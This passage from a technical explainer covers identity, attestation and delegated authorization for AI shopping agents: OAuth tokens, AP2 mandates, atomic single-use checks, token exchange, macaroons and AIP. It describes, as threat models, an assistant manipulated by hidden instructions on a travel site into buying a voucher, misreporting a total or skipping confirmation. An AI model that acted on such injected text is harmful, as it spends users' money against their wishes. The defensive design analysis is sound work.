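| Google Play Integrity | Google's verdict on the device, the application and the user's account | Where the signing key is |
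| TPM evidence | The key is in a genuine TPM, and the computer started with particular software | Which program is using the key now |

Play Integrity doesn't examine the key, so the provider has to link the key to Play Integrity's result itself. It can do this by having the assistant put a hash of its public key into the value that Google signs. The provider still needs separate evidence from Android to know that the key is in hardware.

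TPM evidence matters most for Mara's laptop. While the laptop starts, each stage of the software computes a hash of the next and adds it to a register in the TPM. The TPM can then sign the register values together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier compares the values with a list of known good ones, which someone has to update whenever a manufacturer changes its firmware. The TPM can also certify that it holds the assistant's key. But the registers normally record only how the laptop started, not whether the assistant or malware is requesting a signature an hour later.

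The ticket seller usually sees none of this evidence. McGuinness forbids the authorization server from passing on the raw runtime evidence and recommends sending a coarse assurance level instead. That reveals less about Mara's device, but the seller has to trust the verifier's judgment and know what kind of check took place. For an ordinary local agent in McGuinness's scheme, the platform vouches only that it gave the session to a logged-in account and tied it to a key. He forbids platforms from presenting this as hardware attestation.

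The check may also be old. Hardt expects that a provider that attests a phone at enrolment usually won't attest it again at every renewal, so the seller could receive a ten-minute-old token based on evidence from last year.

### What attestation can't show about the model

Mara's phone could pass every check and the assistant could still follow the hidden message on the travel site and order the gift voucher, because the evidence doesn't cover the text the model reads.

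Evidence from the phone doesn't identify the model if the model runs on the provider's servers. McGuinness's draft has an optional `agent_model` claim that names the main model in the agent's configuration, but the platform may send individual requests to other models. If the platform changes the main model during a session, it has to issue a new statement before the agent can get further tokens through the scheme. The authorization server can't detect whether the platform has failed to do this. Unless an independent party has checked the claim, it is only the platform's own account of which model it uses.

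An attester could include a hash of the assistant's built-in instructions, which would expose a copy with altered instructions. This wouldn't cover what the model reads later, because no one can say in advance what the hash of a session full of web pages should be. Even a complete and accurate record of the model's input wouldn't be enough to predict what the model will do. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, and they conclude that a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee its behaviour. A device also can't measure what the model is trying to achieve.

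### Clones and restored backups

A per-installation identifier works only if each installation has its own key. If Mara's assistant keeps its durable key in a file, she can duplicate the key by accident, for example by copying her whole disk to a new laptop and giving the old one to her partner without erasing it. Both laptops then sign as the same agent, so the ticket seller can't tell them apart or block one without blocking the other.

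If the key is in hardware, the copied disk contains everything except the key. The new laptop can't renew its credential, so the assistant has to enrol again and gets a new identifier. The seller then treats the assistant as an unknown agent, even though it is Mara's only working copy. AAuth's person tokens identify Mara rather than her agent, so with them she keeps her account at the seller. Hardware binding is less reliable in a virtual machine, where the TPM may be software and a copy of the machine may include the TPM's keys.

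Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce an agent's uniqueness without hardware binding, because anyone with the model weights can run many copies. For the ticket seller, copied weights matter much less than copied keys, because thousands of assistants can use the same model and still have separate identities.

A provider can also look for clones without special hardware. At each renewal, it could send the assistant a new random value and require that value the next time. If two copies start from the same disk, one will eventually present a value that the other has already used. Some OAuth servers replace refresh tokens at every use for this reason. The provider learns that there are two copies but not which one is the original. The check also raises a false alarm if Mara restores last week's backup on the same laptop, because the backup contains last week's value. In both cases,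 the provider could sensibly ask her to log in again.

### Agents that only their user vouches for

AAuth's documents conflict on whether Mara may run an assistant under her own web domain and act as her own agent provider. The main text of the protocol draft allows it, and Hardt's guidance for providers explains how to do it. But an appendix to the draft requires every agent to hold a token from a separate provider, because combining the two roles removes a check on the agent's conduct. A service would have trouble enforcing that rule, because it verifies Mara's token as it would any other provider's and can't tell from the token whether her domain serves anyone else.

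The seller learns from such an agent that whoever controls this domain also placed last month's order. The identifier doesn't reliably show which instance is calling, because Mara could give ten copies of the agent the same identifier or invent a thousand identifiers for one copy. A cautious seller would therefore set its limits per domain and raise them as the domain completes more purchases.

In Ni and Liu's alternative, an owner vouches for an agent by signing its credential request, for example with a hardware security key. An identity server then issues a credential that names both the agent and its owner. This gives the service a person or organization to hold responsible, but only if the identity server already has a trustworthy copy of the owner's key. Ni and Liu warn that a rogue agent might persuade its owner to sign a malicious request.

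A service could avoid these uncertainties by accepting only agents on attested devices, but this would exclude people who control their own software. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, fails Play Integrity's standard device check because Google hasn't certified it, although it may be safer than an old phone that passes. An assistant that Mara compiled herself wouldn't match any published application. Similar concerns helped end Web Environment Integrity, a 2023 proposal from Google to let websites request similar attestation from browsers. Google dropped it within months, after strong criticism that it would let a few companies decide which devices could use the web.

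The objection is persuasive for ordinary purchases. Attestation would show the ticket seller that Mara's phone is genuine, but a fraudster can buy a genuine phone, and a manipulated assistant would still pass attestation. Attestation makes more sense for a bank, where a stolen key could cost a customer their savings. Hardt recommends roughly this division, with attestation optional for most consumer agents and usual in finance and healthcare. He also suggests that a provider could state in the agent token whether it had attested the device. The seller could then accept an unattested assistant for a 118-euro ticket and ask Mara to confirm a larger order herself.

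## How does a credential show what the agent is allowed to do?

A valid signature shows the ticket seller that an order came from the assistant on Mara's laptop, but the assistant's signature on an order for the gift voucher would be just as valid. The seller can check whether Mara authorized the order if the seller's software can compare it with a record of what she allowed the assistant to do.

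### From scopes to spending limits

In OAuth, the access token carries the grant. A plain token for Mara's ticket might contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.tickets.example",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "sub": "mara",
  "aud": "https://tickets.example",
  "scope": "fares:read orders:write",
  "exp": 1791378000,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "...hash of the laptop's public key..." }
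}
```

Here `iss` is the authorization server that issued the token, and `exp` is its expiry time, 1 p.m. Kasselman and colleagues require a service to consider both the agent's and the user's identifiers, along with the other claims, when it decides on a request. Some authorization servers instead issue a random string, and the service has to look up its meaning on the server. The lookup is an extra step, but it returns current information, and the token itself reveals nothing about Mara.

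A scope is a string whose meaning the authorization server and the service have agreed on in advance. The token can only include or omit `orders:write`, so it can't set a spending limit of 120 euros. With this token, the assistant could spend more than that, for example on season passes, until one o'clock.

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension from 2023, adds structured data. The client sends a list called `authorization_details`, in which each entry has a type and whatever fields the designer of that type has chosen. A ticket seller could define one like this:

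```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "ticket_purchase",
  "quantity": 1,
  "max_total": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "120.00" },
  "passenger": "Mara",
  "travel_date": "2026-10-09"
}]
```

The authorization server shows Mara these details and attaches the ones she approves to the token. Both the server and the seller have to support the type, so an assistant that has just discovered a seller must first learn how that seller describes a purchase. The assistant also has to fill in the fields from Mara's sentence. If it writes 1,200 instead of 120 and Mara doesn't notice on the approval page, the server will issue a valid token with the wrong figure.

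Transaction tokens narrow the grant further, but only inside the seller's own systems, where an access token can leak through a log. To limit that risk, Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token on arrival for a transaction token, which contains a unique identifier and the details of the order, such as the amount. Nobody can use the transaction token as an access token or for a different amount. But each order gets its own transaction token, so this doesn't stop the assistant from ordering twice.

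### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

If the assistant reaches the seller through an MCP server, its grant will usually be broad. Zhou and Zhang's survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the scopes in MCP's authorization rules, which build on OAuth 2.1, as coarse. It contrasts these rules with research systems that tie authority to single operations.

In the version of MCP dated 25 November 2025, authorization is optional. Its authorization rules apply to servers reached over HTTP, while a server running on Mara's laptop should take its credentials from its local environment. A remote server that follows the rules must check that a token names it as the audience, and must not forward that token to another service. Kasselman and colleagues call this forwarding an antipattern and recommend that the tool exchange the token for a new one that suits the service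 behind it.

That version of MCP doesn't require key-bound tokens. Clients send bearer tokens, and the audience check only prevents a stolen token from working at other servers that follow the specification. MCP changes quickly, and a later revision may add stricter requirements.

### Checking the 120-euro order

The seller should accept an order only if all of these conditions hold:

$$\text{accept} = \text{proof} \land \text{audience} \land \text{unexpired} \land \text{within grant} \land \text{unused}$$

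The sign $\land$ means "and", so failing any one condition is enough for refusal. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity and payments company ChainIT, gives a similar ten-condition test for payments. That test also requires recent revocation information, so that a grant Mara cancelled this morning doesn't pass this afternoon.

Suppose Mara's token includes the purchase details above, and the seller treats the grant as good for one purchase. The test then gives these results:

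| Order | Result | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket for Friday, 118 euros, at noon | Accept | None |
| The same order, signed with a key from another laptop | Refuse | Proof |
| The same order, sent to a different seller | Refuse | Audience |
| The same order, at five past one | Refuse | Unexpired |
| A 118-euro fare with a 4-euro booking fee | Refuse | Within grant |
| A gift voucher for 100 euros | Refuse | Within grant |
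| Another ticket for Friday, 90 euros, ten minutes after the first | Refuse | Unused |
| A non-refundable ticket on a slow train, 119 euros | Accept | None |

The order with the booking fee fails because Mara's limit applies to the total, including the fee. If the seller had defined the field as a maximum fare, the same order would pass and she would pay 122 euros. The seller also has to calculate the total from its own prices, since a manipulated assistant could report a lower total.

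If the credential had carried only the scope `orders:write`, the voucher and the booking fee would have passed too. The slow train passes every version of the test, because Mara set no condition on speed or refunds.

### Two orders at the same moment

Whether a grant is unused can change between the seller's check and the sale. Suppose the seller is slow to reply and the assistant retries with a new proof. Two of the seller's machines receive the orders at almost the same time:

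1. Machine A looks up the grant and finds it unused.
2. Machine B looks up the grant and finds it unused.
3. Machine A sells a ticket and marks the grant as used.
4. Machine B sells a ticket and marks the grant as used.

Mara now has two tickets, and checking a list of used proofs would not have stopped either order. She could also end up with two tickets without a retry if the assistant and one of its sub-agents each bought one.

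To prevent this, the seller has to check the grant and claim it in one atomic operation, meaning one that no other operation can interrupt. In a database, that can be a single command:

```
UPDATE grants SET state = 'reserved'
WHERE id = 'mara-friday' AND state = 'unused';
```

The database applies the two machines' commands one after the other. The first command changes one row. The second finds no unused grant and changes no rows, so the seller refuses its order. The seller marks the grant as used once the payment succeeds, or makes it available again if the payment fails.

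A budget works the same way. If the budget is $B$, the agent has spent $S$, and pending orders have reserved $R$, the ledger accepts a new order for amount $a$ only if

$$S + R + a \le B.$$

Blackburn and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent with 5,000 dollars left for the month and two simultaneous requests for 4,000 dollars each. Either request would fit the budget alone, but the two together exceed it. In their design, the ledger reserves 4,000 dollars for one request and refuses the other because only 1,000 remains. The agent then receives a single-use credential for the exact payment, tied to its key and valid for seconds or minutes. The credential contains a hash of the payment's details, including the recipient, amount and fees. The program that submits the payment recomputes the hash from the instruction it is about to send. If a person has to approve the payment, the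 ledger reserves the money first so that no other request can take it while they decide.

The white paper reports no experiment, and ChainIT sells the system it describes. But the reservation is ordinary database practice, so there is little reason to doubt that it works. If a payment times out, nobody knows whether it went through. Releasing the reservation then risks a second purchase, while keeping it could block a legitimate one. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, the system looks up the payment by its original reference before anyone submits another.

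Who can keep the ledger depends on which sellers the token covers. If Mara's token names one seller, that seller can keep it. If she authorizes one ticket from any seller, two sellers could each check their own records, find no earlier purchase, and sell her a ticket. A party that both sellers consult, such as the issuer of the grant or the payment provider, then has to make the reservation. This adds a call to every purchase and lets that party see where Mara shops.

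### AP2's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the agent's permissions in a signed document called a mandate. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. FIDO Alliance working groups are continuing to standardize it, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items, and a payment mandate shows the credential provider, which supplies the card or other means of payment, that the agent may pay for them. Both can be open, meaning that they contain conditions, or closed, meaning that they authorize one particular purchase. If Mara is at her laptop, she can approve the closed mandates herself. If she wants the assistant to buy the ticket while she sleeps, the process has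 six steps:

1. The assistant repeats back what it thinks she wants and drafts open mandates with her conditions.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code without a language model, shows her the conditions. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the signed mandates name the assistant's public key.
3. The assistant finds a train, and the seller signs a checkout with the items and the price.
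4. The assistant puts a hash of that checkout into two closed mandates and signs them with its own key.
5. The seller checks the checkout mandates, and the credential provider checks the payment mandates. Each compares the purchase with Mara's conditions in ordinary code.
6. The credential provider issues a payment credential for this checkout, and the seller completes the sale.

Both closed mandates contain the same hash, so nobody can use the payment mandate for a different checkout. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, the checkout mandate also contains the seller's signature, so the assistant's signature covers the terms the seller has committed to.

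The separation can keep Mara's budget hidden from the seller. With the OAuth token above, the seller can read her 120-euro limit and might be tempted to charge 119.99 euros. In AP2, the budget belongs in the payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider. The assistant may show each party only the conditions that party needs.

Mara can sign the mandate with her own digital credential, and in AP2's example the request for her signature includes a nonce. Alternatively, the agent provider can sign with a key that merchants trust. This is easier for Mara, but the merchant then has to rely on the provider's claim that she gave her approval.

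AP2 handles repeated use less convincingly. To prevent several purchases under the same grant, the specification forbids the shopping agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But the specification also treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, and a compromised agent won't follow the rule. In *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of version 0.2, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) make the verifiers responsible for preventing this instead. Their requirements allow each closed mandate to authorize only one purchase, and an open mandate to cover several only if its conditions permit this and the total stays within the limit. They found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own test system.

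### A test of single-use mandates

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, tested a verifier that stands between agents and merchants. The researchers work at eBay and, according to Aviv and colleagues, studied AP2's first version. For every request, their verifier checks the mandate's signature and age, and then does two things that they found missing from AP2:

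- It computes a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action, and compares it with a hash in the signed mandate. A mandate for the ticket seller therefore fails at a pharmacy.
- It records the mandate's nonce in a shared registry with an atomic operation that succeeds only if the nonce isn't there yet. A second use of the mandate therefore fails, even if both requests arrive together.

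In simulations with a mock merchant, a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the attacks, while the full verifier stopped all of them without refusing any legitimate request. With the nonce alone, the verifier caught repeated use in the same context but missed mandates redirected to another task or merchant, and with the context hash alone, it did the reverse.

The scores of 0% and 100% are less informative than they look because the baseline had no check that could have caught these attacks. The useful result is that neither check replaces the other. Version 0.2 now ties both mandates to one signed checkout, which should block much of the redirection, but enforcing single use still requires a record of past use.

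Verification took about 3.7 milliseconds at 10,000 requests a second. The signature check, which any verifier needs, took 2.5 milliseconds of this, so the new protections added about 1.2. The memory figures are too optimistic. Lan and colleagues report that the registry levelled off at about 12 megabytes, even when it kept each nonce for 300 seconds, but their test lasted only ten seconds. The registry had received only 100,000 nonces by then, so each took up about 120 bytes. At the same request rate, it would grow to roughly 72 megabytes if it kept nonces for 60 seconds, their default, and to 360 megabytes if it kept them for 300 seconds. A payment company could still easily provide that much memory.

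The 60-second limit suits a closed mandate that the assistant signs just before paying, but not Mara's open mandate, which may have to last all night. Whoever enforces single use of the open mandate has to remember it until it expires. Lan and colleagues also say their verifier needs no change to AP2's mandate format, but it reads a nonce and a context hash from the mandate, so someone has to add them.

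### A click in the assistant's window

Many agents ask for confirmation before they do something important. Mara's assistant might show "Buy this ticket for 118 euros?" with a button. Kasselman and colleagues don't accept her click as authorization, because the seller has only the assistant's report that she clicked. A manipulated assistant could also skip the question.

Kasselman and colleagues want the agent to turn the confirmation into a grant from the authorization server. One method is Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), in which the assistant requests approval through the server, which contacts Mara separately, for instance through an app on her phone. If she agrees, the server issues the token. The assistant can start this process but can't approve the request for her. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA fits poorly when the agent needs approval in the middle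 of a task, and that this may require more design work.

AP2's trusted surface serves the same purpose under a looser rule. According to the documentation, the company behind the shopping agent may provide the surface inside its own application, as long as no language model controls it. Mara would then click in the assistant's window after all. The rule protects her from a manipulated model, but not from a dishonest company or malware that has taken over the application.

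### Does intent matter more than identity?

Some critics think work on agent identity addresses the wrong problem. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares an identity layer for agents to knowing who is knocking without knowing whether to open the door. At FIDO's Authenticate 2026 conference, Dominic Forrest of iProov, a company that sells face verification, was similarly concerned about agents that can show a valid passkey login although nobody has verified what their users intended (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, 2026).

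The critics are right that authentication can't settle what Mara wanted, as the voucher order shows. But the seller can't observe her intent. It can only read a statement of it, which anyone could have written. A note that reads "Mara wants a gift voucher" could come from Mara, the assistant or the travel site that deceived the assistant. The seller can rely on such a statement only if it names the key that signed the order and was either signed by Mara or issued by a server that had authenticated her. Checking intent therefore requires authenticating both the source of the statement and the sender of the order.

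Even then, the seller learns what Mara approved, which may differ from what she wanted. AP2's documentation is therefore too strong in calling its mandates proof of the user's intent. Aviv and colleagues show that an attacker can alter the catalogue data, tool results or messages that the agent reads before anyone signs. Suppose a travel site falsely reports that refundable fares have sold out. The assistant drafts a mandate for a non-refundable ticket, Mara signs it, and every later check succeeds.

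Aviv and colleagues rate this kind of manipulation 7.2 out of 10, above the 6.7 they give to several agents reusing one mandate at once. Each rating averages a standard severity score with a second score for how much an agent's autonomy, tools and similar features worsen the problem. On the standard score alone, reuse is more serious, at 8.9 against 8.3 for manipulation. But an atomic check is a known remedy for reuse, while nobody has a comparable check for a misleading web page.

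### How often should the agent ask?

Mara could protect herself by adding conditions: refundable, direct, before noon, second class. The seller can check each one, but Mara has to read them all before she approves. Frequent prompts add to the burden. Biometric Update reported that Ryan Galluzzo of NIST warned about "consent exhaustion" at the same conference.

iProov's answer is to require a live scan of the user's face for important decisions, on the grounds that an agent can't supply one. This would give the seller better evidence that Mara was present but, like a touch on a sensor, wouldn't show that she had read the order.

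Asking less often seems more promising. Zhou and Zhang describe several research systems that attempt this. One steers the agent towards plans that need fewer approvals. Another, Janus, applies the user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining requests to an assistant that can consult the user. Others predict a user's answer from earlier choices. Prediction is the riskiest approach, because a guess that Mara would allow something doesn't mean she has allowed it. Zhou and Zhang also distinguish information that may inform a decision from a source with the authority to approve it. For example, the assistant can use a ticket price from a travel site, but the site can't raise Mara's limit.

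Blackburn and colleagues let an agent act alone within fixed bounds and require a person's approval outside them, such as for a larger amount, a payment that can't be reversed, or a new recipient. Each approval covers only that transaction. Their rule about new recipients makes sense for a company that pays the same suppliers every month. For Mara, it would trigger a prompt at every unfamiliar shop, which is where her assistant is most useful. It would be better to prompt her for any order above a low spending limit.

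## How does an agent pass part of its authority to a sub-agent?

Mara's assistant holds a token that lets it search for fares and buy one ticket for up to 120 euros. Its sub-agent only needs to search. The simplest approach is to give the sub-agent a copy of the assistant's token, which is the practice Rampalli complained about at the IETF.

If the token works only with the assistant's key, the sub-agent needs a copy of the key too. The ticket seller then receives the same token and equally valid signatures from both programs, and can't tell which one is calling. If one floods the seller with requests, the seller has to block both. Mara can't cut off only the sub-agent either, because cancelling the token also stops the assistant from working. The search may take two minutes, but the sub-agent's copy works until the token expires at one o'clock. The sub-agent also reads unfamiliar travel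 sites, any of which might contain hidden instructions to buy something.

The assistant could instead keep its token and key, and send the searches itself whenever the sub-agent asks. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) calls this proxying. It lets the assistant refuse anything except a fare search, and the seller needs no changes. That may be good enough for a helper on the same laptop. But every request has to pass through the assistant, and the seller can't tell which ones came from the sub-agent. To avoid this, the assistant can ask a server for a narrower credential, or make one from the credential it already has.

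### Trading a token for a narrower one

OAuth Token Exchange, published in January 2020, is the standard way to ask for a new credential. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a request in which a client sends an authorization server one token and receives another. They leave key binding to other specifications, and DPoP can supply it. For the fare search, the two could work together like this:

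1. The sub-agent generates a key pair and gets a short-lived token that identifies it, for example from the company behind the assistant.
2. The sub-agent signs a DPoP proof for the authorization server, and gives the proof and its identity token to the assistant.
3. The assistant authenticates to the server and sends the exchange request with the sub-agent's proof.
4. The server checks the tokens and the proof, and decides whether its policy allows this delegation.
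5. The server issues a new token, which the assistant passes to the sub-agent.

With the long type names shortened, the request in step 3 contains:

```
grant_type:          token-exchange
resource:            https://tickets.example
scope:               fares:read
subject_token:       ...the assistant's token from Mara...
subject_token_type:  access_token
actor_token:         ...the sub-agent's identity token...
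actor_token_type:    jwt
```

The subject token identifies the person the request is for, and the actor token identifies the program that will act. If the assistant's own token already named it as an actor, the new token might contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.tickets.example",
  "aud": "https://tickets.example",
  "sub": "mara",
  "scope": "fares:read",
  "exp": 1791375300,
  "act": {
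    "sub": "https://assistant.example/instances/search-1",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://assistant.example/instances/sess-41"
    }
  },
  "cnf": { "jkt": "...hash of the sub-agent's public key..." }
}
```

The token no longer permits placing orders, and it expires at 12:15. Its outer `act` claim identifies the sub-agent as the current actor, and the inner one identifies the assistant as the previous actor. The seller can now log the two programs separately and block one of them. According to Jones and colleagues, the seller must base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. It can record the assistant's involvement but must not use it in that decision.

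The `act` claim depends on the actor token. If the assistant sends only the subject token, the server can issue a token that identifies only Mara. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the seller can't distinguish the token's holder from her. Even when the request contains both tokens, the server may omit the actor from the token it issues.

The server also has to decide whether this sub-agent may act for Mara. Her original token can contain a `may_act` claim that names a permitted actor. That works for a fixed pair of programs, but the assistant created this sub-agent after the server issued Mara's token, so the token couldn't have named it. The server needs a more general rule, such as accepting any sub-agent that the company behind the assistant has identified.

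An authorization server that exchanges tokens carelessly could undo the protection of key binding. Suppose a thief copies the assistant's DPoP token from a log. The token is useless at the seller without the assistant's key, but the thief could send it to the authorization server as a subject token, with a proof from the thief's own key, and ask for a replacement. Jones and colleagues warn that without client authentication, anyone with a compromised token can trade it for others. DPoP alone doesn't solve this, because the request contains only one proof, and in Mara's case it comes from the sub-agent's key. The server therefore needs separate evidence that the assistant agreed to the exchange, but an assistant on a private laptop often has no client credential to supply that evidence.

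Several drafts try to make the results of an exchange more predictable. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications represent delegated actors inconsistently. A related proposal, *Standardize act Across Assertion Grants and JWT Access Tokens*, puts the current caller's key at the top level of the token and allows earlier actors' keys inside the nested claims. It notes that the service can't enforce the binding if a server checks the caller's key but leaves it out of the token it issues. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that Token Exchange has no common rules for extending, disclosing or validating a chain of actors over several exchanges.

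*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), an individual draft, puts a delegation server between the agents and the services. The server keeps Mara's real credentials in its vault. Each agent generates its own key and receives a DPoP-bound token that lists permitted operations, resources and limits, such as ten calls. When the assistant delegates to the sub-agent, the server checks that the sub-agent's permissions are a strict subset of the assistant's. Sweeney recommends tokens that last 15 minutes and chains of at most five delegations. For services that accept only ordinary OAuth tokens, the server makes the call itself and returns the answer. The agents have no passwords or OAuth tokens to leak, but the server holds all of them, as Drift did for its customers, and receives every request.

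### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict without contacting anyone. Birgisson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, built it from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Nobody can feasibly compute the string without the key, or work back from the string to the key. For each macaroon, the ticket seller picks an identifier $id$ and a secret root key $K$, and computes

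$$sig_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id).$$

Each restriction on the macaroon is called a caveat. Adding one means applying the function again, with the previous result as the key:

$$sig_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(sig_{i-1}, caveat_i).$$

The holder receives the identifier, the list of caveats and the last signature, but none of the earlier ones. Suppose the assistant has a macaroon with one caveat, "total at most 120 euros", and the signature $sig_1$. It can prepare a narrower one for the sub-agent as follows:

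1. The assistant adds a second caveat, "operation = search".
2. It computes $sig_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(sig_1, caveat_2)$.
3. It gives the sub-agent the identifier, both caveats and $sig_2$, and keeps $sig_1$ to itself.
4. The sub-agent sends what it received to the seller with a fare search.
5. The seller finds $K$, recomputes the chain, compares the result with $sig_2$, and checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

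If the sub-agent deletes the second caveat, the seller computes $sig_1$, which doesn't match the $sig_2$ it received. The sub-agent would have to send $sig_1$ instead, but it can't recover $sig_1$ from $sig_2$, because $sig_1$ was the HMAC key used to compute $sig_2$ and HMAC's output doesn't reveal its key. Adding "operation = order" wouldn't help either, because the request must satisfy every caveat, and no request is both a search and an order. The seller also refuses a macaroon with a caveat it can't confirm, so a misspelled restriction causes a refusal instead of being ignored.

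A plain macaroon is still a bearer credential. A thief who copies the sub-agent's macaroon has everything the seller checks and can use it to search for fares, or to buy a ticket if the copied macaroon is the assistant's. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that a client add caveats just before it sends a macaroon, for example limiting its use to one network address and a few seconds. The copy in the seller's log would then have expired by the time anyone read it.

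A caveat can also require proof of possession, so that each request must include a message signed with a particular key. The assistant could name the sub-agent's public key in such a caveat to turn a bearer credential into a key-bound one without a server's help. The signed message still needs a nonce or another fresh value to prevent replay. Madden (2024) describes a way to combine this with OAuth that lets a token holder add the usual claims for scope, audience, expiry and key as caveats.

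Birgisson and colleagues consider third-party caveats their main innovation. The assistant can use one to make the sub-agent's macaroon depend on a service that the seller has never dealt with. For instance, the assistant might require an approval service to confirm that Mara's task is still active:

1. The assistant picks a new secret $r$. It encrypts $r$ and the condition for the approval service, and encrypts $r$ again with the macaroon's current signature as the key.
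2. It adds both encrypted pieces to the macaroon as a caveat and computes the next signature.
3. The sub-agent sends the first piece to the approval service, which checks the condition and returns a second macaroon with $r$ as its root key. This one might last a minute.
4. The sub-agent sends both macaroons to the seller. The seller can recompute every signature in the chain, so it can decrypt the second piece, recover $r$ and check the approval.

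The seller learns that somebody confirmed a condition, but it can't read the condition. Before step 4, the sub-agent ties the approval to the main macaroon, for example by hashing their signatures together, so that a dishonest seller can't use the approval elsewhere. The drawback is that the sub-agent has to contact a server again.

Macaroons are a poor fit for an assistant that shops in many places. Checking a macaroon requires $K$, and anyone who has $K$ can make a macaroon with any caveats. The seller therefore can't let a railway company check its macaroons without also letting it forge them. The assistant also needs a separate macaroon from every seller, and both sides have to agree on what the caveats mean. Madden lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

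### Chains of public-key signatures

Public-key signatures can produce the same kind of chain. In the version that Birgisson and colleagues describe, each holder creates a key pair for the next one. If $rules_i$ are the restrictions in block $i$ of the token, the signature on that block is

$$s_i = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_i, rules_i \,\|\, pk_{i+1}).$$

The issuer signs block 0 with $sk_0$ and gives the assistant $sk_1$. The assistant generates a new key pair, $(pk_2, sk_2)$, signs block 1 with $sk_1$, and gives the sub-agent both blocks and $sk_2$. To use the token, the sub-agent must prove it holds the private key for the last public key in the chain. It can't use the token with block 1 removed, because the last public key would then be $pk_1$ and it doesn't have $sk_1$.

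Anyone with the issuer's public key can check such a token but can't use that key to forge one. The railway company could therefore verify the sub-agent's token as easily as the seller could. Mara's own software could also sign the first block, so that one token works at many sellers, provided each seller has reason to believe the key is hers.

Birgisson and colleagues preferred HMAC mainly because it was faster and easier to deploy. On their 2.33 GHz server, computing an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, an RSA signature took 458 microseconds, and generating an RSA key pair took 54 milliseconds. Key generation was the most serious obstacle because the chain needs a new key pair for every delegation, but newer signature schemes have largely removed that obstacle.

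Biscuit is a token format of this kind. According to Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, it combines Ed25519, a fast signature scheme, with blocks that holders can add but not remove. Its restrictions are written in Datalog, a small logic language that can express more than a list of scopes. One rule might require the tool to be on a given list, and another might cap the budget at 50. Biscuit defines only the token, not how a service finds out whose key signed the first block or how an agent should send the token over MCP.

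### The Agent Identity Protocol

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which Prakash published in March 2026, adds these missing parts. It has two token forms. The compact form is a 356-byte signed JSON Web Token for a single hop, such as Mara's assistant calling one tool. The chained form is a Biscuit token for delegation through several agents. An agent can't extend a compact token, so the issuer has to make a new token in the chained form before the assistant can delegate.

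In the chained form, Mara's software would sign a first block with the permitted actions, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations (three by default). The assistant would add a block that names the sub-agent, allows only searching, and gives a reason such as "find fares for Friday". Each delegation must state a reason. A short-lived sub-agent can use its public key as its name, so it doesn't have to register anywhere. When it finishes, it can add a final block with a hash of its result and the cost. This block is only the sub-agent's own account of its work unless someone else checks and signs it.

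Prakash defines the budget as a ceiling for one token, and the service that checks the token doesn't add up what the agent has spent. Two booking agents with 120 euros each could therefore spend 240 between them, unless a shared ledger like ChainIT's tracked their purchases.

Prakash measured the cost on an Apple M3 Max laptop. Verifying a compact token took 0.049 milliseconds on average in Rust and 0.189 milliseconds in Python. These widely quotable figures don't apply to delegation, because a compact token has no chain. The chained form was slower and grew with each block:

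| Delegations | Size, Python | Size, Rust | Verification, Python | Verification, Rust |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 444 bytes | 520 bytes | 0.110 ms | 0.188 ms |
| 1 | 832 bytes | 940 bytes | 0.178 ms | 0.292 ms |
| 3 | 1,512 bytes | 1,696 bytes | 0.315 ms | 0.516 ms |
| 5 | 2,196 bytes | 2,448 bytes | 0.447 ms | 0.745 ms |

Prakash reports that each delegation block adds 340 to 380 bytes. This is correct from the second block on, but the first adds 388 bytes in Python and 420 in Rust. Rust was faster than Python for compact tokens but slower for chained ones, which Prakash attributes to the Rust library evaluating the Datalog rules more thoroughly.

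He also ran ten delegations between two agents that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. AIP took 2.35 of the 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%, and the model's work took nearly all the rest. This is good evidence that the cryptography adds little delay. It is weaker evidence about performance over a network, since Prakash ran the tests on one machine and hasn't deployed AIP with real users. A service that meets an unfamiliar issuer may also have to fetch the issuer's public key over the internet, which could easily take longer than all the signature checks.

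Prakash tested security by running six attacks 100 times each, for 600 attempts, against AIP, ordinary signed JSON Web Tokens, and a system with no authentication. The system with no authentication stopped none of them.

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool outside the granted scope | Refused | Refused |
| Delegate again after reaching the limit | Refused | Accepted |
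| Present a token that expired a minute ago | Refused | Refused |
| Present a token signed with an unrelated key | Refused | Refused |
| Delegate with an empty reason | Refused | Accepted |
| Change one character of the token | Refused | Refused |

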